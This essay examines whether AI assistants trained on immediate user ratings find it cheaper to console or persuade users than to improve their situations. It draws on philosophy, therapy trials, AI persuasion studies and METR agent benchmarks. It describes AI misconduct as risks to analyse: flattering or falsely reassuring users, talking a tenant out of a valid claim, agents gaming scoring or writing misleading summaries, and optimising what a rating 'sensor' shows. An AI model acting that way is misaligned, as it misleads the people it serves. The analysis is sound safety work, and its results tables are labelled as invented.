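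Epictetus' example of Socrates' calm suggests that distress depends on how a person judges an event, but it doesn't show that the calm judgment is right. The Stoics needed a further premise to show that, namely that nothing is truly good or bad except a person's own character. If that premise is true, the widower's grief is a mistake. Epictetus advises people to prepare for such losses by reminding themselves, as they kiss a wife or child, that they are kissing a mortal.

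In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Albert Ellis and the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed treatments based on the idea that judgments cause distress, and both credited the Stoics. In cognitive therapy, a patient writes down the thought that came with a bad mood, looks for evidence for and against it, and tries a more exact one. The woman with the critical appraisal might replace "I'm a failure" with "my reports were late this year, and my clients like working with me". Therapists don't need the Stoic premise about character, and they can treat sadness after a death as reasonable. But they assume that depressed people often judge themselves too harshly, in which case a more accurate judgment should also be less painful.

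*The Long-Run Effects of Psychotherapy on Depression, Beliefs, and Economic Outcomes* (Bhat, de Quidt and colleagues, 2023) followed up two trials in Goa, India, that had randomly assigned 775 depressed adults to a brief course of therapy or to a control group. Four to five years later, the researchers found 589 of them, gave them a paid task, and asked how likely they were to rank in the top half of a group of ten. They then gave each person a series of imperfect hints about their rank. People in the control group were overconfident. They raised their estimates about 73% as far as they should have after good hints and barely lowered them after bad ones. People who had received therapy started out just as overconfident, but they responded more evenly to good and bad hints and ended up less overconfident.

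The same people were also less likely to say they felt like failures. Therapy seems to have made their general view of themselves kinder and their view of one performance more accurate. Their reasoning improved only partly, since they underreacted to good news even more than the control group did.

### Contentment in a bad situation

A more comfortable judgment can also hide a bad situation. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argues against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting what they can't have, then by that standard they lose nothing by going without it. Elster thinks the fox's contentment is a poor guide to its welfare, because being unable to reach the grapes changed the fox's preference without its noticing.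 He contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can get, as the Stoics recommended.

In Aesop's fable, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An assistant that talks a tenant out of a valid claim to a deposit leads the tenant to think the same way about money they could have recovered.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction for a similar reason. People who live with lasting deprivation often learn to enjoy small comforts and give up hopes that seem unrealistic, so their reported satisfaction understates what they lack. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers and 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, although Sen considered widows more deprived. He proposed judging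 welfare by what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water but didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme taught them otherwise, they became much more discontented and began to demand clean water and electricity. The programme would have looked like a failure if it had been judged by a satisfaction survey that week.

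Nussbaum accepts that some adaptation is good. Children who wish they could fly like birds drop the wish and are probably better off. To tell good adaptation from bad, she relies on an account of what everyone is entitled to regardless of what they currently want, including health and bodily safety. Critics such as the philosopher Uma Narayan reply that when a woman with few options bargains carefully, outsiders too easily mistake this for resignation.

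Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) considers contentment with no basis in fact. It describes a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are really floating in a tank and don't know it. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life. He argued that we want to do things, not only feel that we are doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not, and to be in contact with something deeper than a man-made world. If he is right, a person's life can go badly in ways they never feel.

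People may refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay. Even so, few people would want an assistant to persuade the widower that his wife was away on a long trip, however much happier it made him.

### Cash compared with therapy

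Economists have tested whether it costs more to change people's circumstances or their thinking. Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro (2021), in *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program*, studied 5,756 people in rural Kenya. According to *The Impact of Cash Transfers and Psychotherapy on Well-being in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, the researchers randomly assigned 233 villages to cash, therapy, both or neither. The cash was worth $485, about 20 months of one person's consumption. In the therapy, community health workers taught people ways to solve problems, manage stress and find support over five 90-minute individual sessions.

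| Result after one year, compared with neither | Cash | Therapy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly consumption | +20% | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Assets | +47% | No significant effect | +41% |
| Household revenue | +26% | No significant effect | +17% |
| Psychological wellbeing (standard deviations) | +0.23 | No effect | +0.27 |

Therapy had no measurable benefit, even for people who were highly distressed at the start. The economist Markus Goldstein writes in the World Bank's *Maybe money can buy happiness* that it also cost much more than the cash. So in these villages, improving people's situations was the cheaper way to get them to judge their own lives more favorably.

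The researchers also tested something close to changing people's judgment alone. They told some people in the control group that they expected participants like them to give higher answers to the survey, and told others that they expected lower ones. The two groups' answers didn't differ, so a one-sentence suggestion evidently did little to change how these people described their own lives. Persuasive conversations with AI have moved opinions much further.

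This therapy's failure may not generalise. It had worked before in Kenya, with urban women who had experienced gender-based violence, and researchers measured that success after three months, not a year. Some of the health workers in the later trial also seemed to achieve large improvements.

Therapy did better in Goa, where the people who had received it were 11 percentage points less likely to be depressed four to five years later. The benefit came entirely from one of the two programmes, which gave six to eight sessions to adults with moderately severe depression. It cost $66 per person and prevented about nine months of depression. The other, for pregnant women with milder depression, had no detectable lasting effect.

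The most favourable comparison is in *August 2024 interim update to 'Talking through depression'* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024). They measure benefits in WELLBYs, each a gain of one point on a 0-to-10 wellbeing scale for a year. They estimate that a $1,000 cash transfer costs $1,220 to deliver and produces about 10 WELLBYs, including benefits to the rest of the household, while a course of therapy from the charity StrongMinds costs $43 and produces 2. A WELLBY therefore costs about $122 through cash and $21 through therapy, a therapy-to-cash ratio of 0.17.

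These estimates are unstable. The Happier Lives Institute first estimated that therapy was 12 times as cost-effective as cash. It later put StrongMinds at 3.7 times, then at 5.3 times in November 2024. McGuire and colleagues judge the quality of the evidence to be low to moderate. They compare treating people who have conditions such as depression to giving cash to poor people, and don't claim that therapy would do more than cash for a randomly chosen poor person. They also measure benefits in WELLBYs, which rely on the kind of self-report Sen distrusted. A woman could gain one WELLBY by correcting a false belief that she is worthless or by resigning herself to dirty water.

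Combining the two treatments has produced mixed results. Tanski, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Poverty-reduction interventions combined with psychological interventions*, reviewed 17 studies. Seven tested whether adding therapy to help with poverty reduced mental health problems further, and none found that it did. Five tested adding help with poverty to therapy. Two of these found that it reduced mental health problems further, and one found that it increased them.

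*Can cash and therapy work in conflict settings?* (Hidrobo, Alderman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of group therapy in Ethiopia had largely faded after 14 to 18 months. A payment of about $279 improved people's finances but not their mental health. Therapy and cash together improved mental health only where there was no fighting.

Money can even make people feel worse. In *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda*, Baird, Özler and colleagues (2024) tested group therapy for teenage girls at risk of depression. After a year, the therapy had raised the share with minimal depression by 20 to 30%, but a year later the gain had disappeared. Some girls also received a lump sum of $69 (J-PAL, *The Impact of Group-based Therapy and Cash Transfers*), and their mental health was considerably worse than that of girls who received therapy alone.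 Baird and colleagues suspect that the girls had plans for the money and were frustrated when their families needed it for essentials during the pandemic.

These trials don't establish a general cost ratio. Therapy seems to be good value for people whose distress depends heavily on how they think and act, but poor value as a substitute for money across a whole population. It also changes more than judgments. The successful programme in Goa mainly taught people to notice which activities lifted their mood and do more of them.

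### An AI wellbeing coach

Much of the cost of therapy is the therapist's time, most of which an AI system could save. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish. Its chatbot asks users about their mood, talks it through with them and suggests exercises such as writing down three good things or paying someone a compliment. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American campuses to use the app for six weeks or to wait.

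By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups, but it fell faster among students with the app, who also reported a growing sense of belonging and more resilience. Their scores for mindfulness and for *flourishing*, a broad measure of meaning and relationships, held steady while the other group's declined. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings. Large effects on symptoms were unlikely because most of these students weren't clinically ill and only 43% used the app at least twice a week throughout.

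It is hard to say whether the app improved students' situations or changed how they judged them. It encouraged students to contact other people, and a student who does so may really become less isolated. But the survey recorded how connected students felt, not whether they had made friends. The waiting group had no substitute activity, such as the hobby chats in the British advice trial, so some of the gains may have come from attention or from expecting to benefit. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

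Flourish also uses feedback on conversations to adapt the chatbot's style to each person, although Cachia and colleagues say that nobody trains the underlying language models on users' data. If a student gives high ratings to conversations that make campus life seem less lonely, the app cannot directly measure whether campus life has become less lonely.

### Four tests

The arguments about adaptation and illusion suggest four tests for a judgment that an assistant has changed:

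1. *Accuracy:* is the new judgment closer to the truth than the old one?
2. *Full information:* would the person keep it after learning all the relevant facts, including how the assistant brought it about?
3. *Request:* did the person ask for this kind of help?
4. *Availability:* could the assistant have helped to improve the situation instead? If it could, the new judgment may be a substitute for real help.

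| Test | Patient learns that "negative" is good news | Woman in therapy stops calling herself a failure | Widower hears that an earlier call wouldn't have saved his wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate? | Yes | Yes, if she still sees her real faults | Depends on the medical facts |
| Survives full information? | Yes | Probably | Depends on the same facts |
| Requested? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he asked for the truth or for comfort |
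| Was improvement still available? | No, he was already healthy | Yes, at work | Not for her death, but perhaps for his loneliness |

The tests all give the same result for the patient. In the woman's case, the first three favour therapy and the fourth, availability, counts against it, because she could also ask for training or look for another job. Applied strictly, the availability test would rule out a treatment that she chose and that makes her see herself more accurately. It is better to consider whether the new judgment makes improvement more likely. Hers does, because someone who thinks she is a failure probably won't apply for another job, whereas the tenant's new judgment ends the claim.

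The tests divide differently in the widower's case. Suppose the hospital's records show that an earlier call probably would have saved his wife, and he begs the assistant to say otherwise. The lie would give him what he asks for, and no improvement can undo the death, but the lie is inaccurate and he would stop believing it if he read the records. Some people would tell it anyway. The assistant may not have to choose between honesty and comfort, because it might be able to say truthfully that he had no way of knowing that night how ill she was. That reply passes all four tests if he accepts that his wife's death is the part of his situation nobody can change. His evenings alone can be improved, though, and an assistant that consoles him every night could make him less likely to join a bereavement group.

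A user can also hold an accurate belief without being fully informed. An assistant may tell the tenant, correctly, that landlords often deduct for stains. The tenant accepts the loss, but wouldn't if they knew that this landlord had missed a legal deadline.

Epictetus advises parents to remind themselves, when they kiss a child, that the child is mortal. This thought passes the first two tests because it is true and the parent already knows all the relevant facts. Most parents still don't want to love their children more guardedly, and only the request test takes this into account. But a request can't be essential, since the malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh hadn't asked anyone to make them discontented.

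When the tests conflict, the full-information test seems the best guide, because it catches both falsehoods and misleading truths. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what the widower would think if he knew everything. The patient's question is easier, since the laboratory report settles it at once.

### The same rating for both

A rating doesn't show whether a response passes these tests. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a worrying medical result, and 900 of them have nothing seriously wrong. One assistant reports each result correctly, and another reassures everyone. People who feel relieved give 4.8 stars, and people who learn that they are seriously ill give 3.5. The honest assistant then averages 4.67 stars and the reassuring one 4.8. The second assistant's reassurance is true and useful for the 900, but the 100 who are seriously ill rate it just as highly at first.

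A developer who responded by penalising all reassurance would make the assistant worse for 900 people to protect 100. Hindsight ratings would help with the sick patients, who would eventually learn the truth, but the widower may never look at the hospital's records.

People can also misjudge whether help with their thinking has worked. In two trials in Goa, Bhat and colleagues asked participants to estimate how much the programme in their trial reduced depression, and paid them for accuracy. Therapy raised these estimates by similar amounts in both trials, although only one programme had a lasting effect. The researchers suggest that patients struggle to tell the effect of treatment from a recovery that would have happened anyway.

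The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that changing a user's judgment is easier than improving their situation, but it changes what follows from that claim. For the 900 healthy patients, this ease is a benefit, because a few words can end weeks of fear. The danger is in training an assistant on ratings that reward the same words when they are false.

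## Whether greater capability widens the asymmetry

Developers have already replaced many of the models in these studies with more capable ones. A more capable assistant should need less effort both to console a tenant and to win back the deposit. The ratio between the two efforts rises or falls depending on which shrinks by the larger proportion.

Suppose a rating point takes 2 minutes of computing if the assistant changes the user's judgment and 3 minutes if it improves the user's situation:

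| Change | Judgment route | Improvement route | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.67 |
| Both costs halve | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 0.67 |
| Only improvement halves | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 1.33 |
| Only judgment halves | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 0.33 |

Falling computer prices lower the cost of everything the assistant writes by the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio of the cost of changing a user's judgment to the cost of improving the user's situation. But a modest difference in how fast the two costs fall matters within a few years. If the ratio starts at about 0.67, and the cost of changing judgment halves every 12 months while the cost of improvement halves every 8, the ratio passes 1 after 14 months. If the two rates are swapped, it falls to 0.33 after two years.

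### Costs that capability doesn't reduce

The assistant's work is only part of what a result requires. A court charges the same filing fee however good the claim is, a landlord has the same number of weeks to answer it, and good advice doesn't make a broken wrist heal faster. Changing a judgment also takes a fixed amount of time and effort, because the user has to read the reply and think about it.

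Count all of this in the same units, and suppose a rating point by the judgment route takes 4 units of the assistant's work and 1 of the user's attention. A point by the improvement route takes 6 units of the assistant's work. The treasurer's spreadsheet formula needs nothing more, but the deposit also needs 4 units of fees, waiting and other people's cooperation. If greater capability divides the assistant's work by *k* and changes nothing else, the cost ratio is (4/*k* + 1)/(6/*k*) for the formula and (4/*k* + 1)/(6/*k* + 4) for the deposit:

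| *k* | Ratio for the formula | Ratio for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 17.3 | 0.26 |

With the same progress, changing the treasurer's judgment takes relatively more resources and changing the tenant's takes relatively fewer. For the deposit, the ratio approaches 0.25, the user's attention divided by the outside costs.

When ratings are immediate, however, the outside resources needed to improve a user's situation don't affect training. Raters compare two pieces of writing, and there is no obvious reason why the effort of producing one should fall faster than the other's as capability grows.

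### Trial and error

Christiano predicts in *What failure looks like* that the gap will widen, because machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever score well. In the comments, Carl Shulman quotes an older argument of Christiano's about a machine whose goal is for its sensors to show good things happening. The machine can either make the world good or control what the sensors receive, and controlling the input involves far fewer constraints. The argument applies to an AI assistant because a user's rating is a sensor of this kind.

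This explains why a gap exists better than it explains why the gap should grow. Once an assistant has found replies that satisfy nearly every tenant, further searching can raise its ratings only a little, but it may still be far from finding plans that work. Christiano says in the same comments that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

Trial and error in training also makes it easier for an assistant to improve a user's situation wherever the results are quick and clear. For example, a developer can have a model write a million programs and reward the ones that pass their tests.

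A critique of the post, also on LessWrong, raises the related question of why ease of measurement should matter more than other things that make progress uneven, such as whether a large dataset exists or whether the task requires causal understanding. Models presumably learn from plenty of both persuasive writing and working code, so the supply of data doesn't clearly favour either route.

Another argument in the critique, based on history, is that people usually notice when a new method solves the wrong problem, and stop using it there. George Dantzig, who invented a widely used method of optimisation in the 1940s, tried it on his own diet, and the computer prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He ruled out vinegar, got 200 stock cubes a day, and after a few more attempts went back to common sense. OpenAI also withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But a tenant who has accepted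 a bad deduction may never notice anything wrong, because the error is less obvious than 500 gallons of vinegar in a diet.

The critique's remaining objection was that by the end of the 2010s there was little sign of the problem. The GPT-4o episode has since weakened that objection, though one episode doesn't establish a trend.

### What has made AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, as in the later contest with professional persuaders.

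| What changed | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the old one | +3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, in open models | +2.3 |
| The same, in commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
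| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

Increasing a model's size alone therefore raises its persuasiveness slowly. If the pattern held indefinitely, doubling a 10-point effect this way would take about two million times as much computing. Among the commercial models, which their developers had trained further in different ways, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness.

The researchers tested trial and error directly by having one model choose among another's drafts. They trained the choosing model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the choosing model picked one. This raised a small open model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts resembled one another.

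The preference models in RLHF do much the same for approval, so if developers trained harder on immediate ratings, changing users' judgments could quickly become easier even if models stopped growing. Developers could make improving users' situations easier just as fast through better training on tests and real outcomes.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When told to give facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. With the most persuasive settings combined, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

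False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Making more claims did increase persuasion, but models that made more claims also made more mistakes. Training for persuasion can therefore make an assistant less accurate even if nothing rewards falsehood. The same mistakes could ruin a tenant's demand letter, so this kind of progress may make it easier for an assistant to change the tenant's judgment and harder to improve the tenant's situation.

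People may also be persuadable only up to a point. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that imply such a limit, and doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments. A limit would stop it from getting easier to change users' judgment, but wouldn't make it harder than it already is. A consoling assistant only needs to leave most tenants satisfied enough to press thumbs-up.

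### Memory and personal data

Assistants increasingly remember their users. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that averaging everyone's preferences produces a model that suits nobody well, and that assistants should learn from each person's ratings, corrections and history. Gârbacea lists psychological manipulation among the risks but considers it manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone.

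Personal data could make it easier for an assistant both to improve a user's situation and to change the user's judgment of it. An assistant can write a better demand letter for a tenant if it remembers the lease and the date the tenant moved out, and it can console the tenant better if it remembers how much they hate conflict.

Personalization has so far had a small measured effect on persuasion. In the British experiments, some models received participants' initial opinions and reasons, and others were also trained on details such as age and political party. Even a model that used all of this information to choose among drafts added less than a point.

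Those were single conversations, whereas *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

People in the first two groups noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more useful or competent. All three ratings rose over the week in every group, including the one whose chatbot started afresh each day. Since nobody measured whether the participants' relationships improved, the ratings could have risen because the conversations got better, because participants got better at asking, or because they got used to the chatbot.

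Personalisation initially made people less inclined to take the advice, by about a third of a point on the researchers' scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel presumptuous if it seems to know you too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet on the first day. It had the same instructions to personalise as the chatbot with the profile, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may have caused the difference. The group using the chatbot with the profile partly caught up over the week.

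Memory may have encouraged people to reveal more. The personal disclosures counted in the study rose faster when the chatbot could remember, although people didn't report being more open. That would give an assistant more information to use, whether to change a user's judgment or to improve the user's situation.

Both studies mainly report averages, which can hide an assistant's ability to pick out a few susceptible users, an ability the model trained by Williams and colleagues showed. If personal data made an AI 20 points more persuasive with 2% of people and no more persuasive with the rest, the average would rise by 0.4 points, about what the British experiments found. Nothing suggests this happened there, but a small average effect can't rule it out. The chatbot in the five-day study also wasn't trained to use what it learned about each person to raise its ratings, and five days is short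 compared with the years of conversations a regular user may build up.

### Agents that can do the work

Greater capability could make it easier to improve a user's situation, mostly by letting assistants act as well as advise. The man who has fallen out with his sister still has to write to her himself. But an agent with access to a tenant's email and the court's website could send the demand letter, track the deadline and file the claim, so the tenant wouldn't have to find the energy to do it.

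The best-known measure of this ability is METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. A model's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and agents usually finish them in a fraction of the human time.

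METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, added that December, was 4 hours and 49 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model in that range, and METR considers figures there too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

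METR (2026) also published a list of limitations by one of the method's main developers. Over the long run, time horizons have doubled every six to seven months, but they grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure, or a doubling every three and a half months. Individual estimates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 falls within that range.

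This is good evidence that real improvement is getting much easier in software, and the eleven-day rewrite of Bun is consistent with it. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking. At that rate, an agent that can manage five hours of programming could manage three to eight minutes of work on a court's website. None of METR's tasks involves several rounds of conversation with a person, so the horizons don't indicate how soon an agent could get a landlord to settle.

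Longer tasks can also make it easier for an assistant to change the user's judgment. A user can check a one-line formula at a glance, but few people will spend hours checking work that would have taken an expert two days. They are more likely to read the agent's summary, which the agent writes itself. METR's reviewers look for runs in which an agent gamed the scoring and correct the results, but ordinary users have no one to do this for them.

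Users may be able to consult a second assistant, though. A tenant who has received a consoling reply can paste it into another chatbot and ask what it leaves out, and a more capable chatbot should find more. Some commenters in the debate over Christiano's post expect AI to strengthen human reasoning in this way. This check depends on the second chatbot having better incentives than the first, because one that also learned from immediate ratings might reassure the tenant again.

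### Why the two trends can't be compared directly

Ten times as much computing adds a point or two of persuasion, while time horizons double in months. These results can't be compared directly, because the persuasion study measures points of agreement per conversation and METR measures hours of human work. Neither measures the effort needed to gain a rating point, so they don't show that improvement is advancing faster than persuasion.

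The agreement scale stops at 100, so someone who starts at 60 can rise by at most 40 points, whereas a time horizon can keep doubling without limit. The persuasion result is also a trend over computing power, while METR's is a trend over time.

Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the effort needed to improve the user's situation either. Suppose the doubling raises an agent's chance of success on a ten-hour task from 30% to 50%. The average number of attempts per success falls from 3.3 to 2, a 40% reduction. For the treasurer's formula, where the chance might rise from 95% to 97%, the reduction is about 2%. A longer horizon doesn't help with a claim that fails because the landlord is bankrupt.

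Finally, the studies differ in whom they involve. British adults gave their opinions on public policy, mostly with nothing personal at stake. METR's tasks have no user, and a program scores the result. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, which is closer to how a user would rate it.

### Measuring both costs together

An experiment could avoid these problems by measuring both routes on the same kind of user, with the same outcome and rating scale. Researchers would recruit people with withheld deposits and people with broken spreadsheets, because the fixed costs should produce opposite trends for the two problems. They would randomly assign each person to one of three generations of a model, which would be told either to help with the problem or to make the person feel better about it. Another group for each problem would get a brief, neutral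 reply, to show what rating people give when the assistant does almost nothing.

Everyone would rate the answer at once and again later. The researchers would record the computing each model used, the time each person spent, any fees, and whether the money arrived or the spreadsheet worked. Invented results for the deposits might look like this, with the neutral reply at 3.0 stars:

| Model and instructions | Rating | Computing used | Computing per extra star |
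|---|---|---|---|
| Older, console | 3.8 | 400 units | 500 units |
| Older, help | 3.6 | 900 units | 1,500 units |
| Newer, console | 3.9 | 360 units | 400 units |
| Newer, help | 4.2 | 720 units | 600 units |

The ratio of computing per star would have risen from 0.33 to 0.67, so consoling would still take less computing, but by a smaller margin. These figures are averages, whereas training responds to what additional computing adds. The researchers should therefore also randomly vary how much computing each model may use and measure how many stars the last few units add.

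Two problems, three models and two instructions make 12 groups, and the neutral replies add two more. If ratings typically vary by about a star, each group needs about 400 people to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 stars, or 5,600 in all. Detecting a change in the ratio would take more people.

That would measure how much effort an assistant uses when it acts. To learn which behaviour emerges first in training, the researchers would also have to train each generation of model on the ratings, without either instruction, and record how quickly consolation and real help each become more common.

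Consoling people who have valid claims could cost them money. The researchers could limit the models to true statements and give everyone full help a week after the first reply, well before any legal deadline. The second rating would then have to come within that week, before most landlords would have answered.
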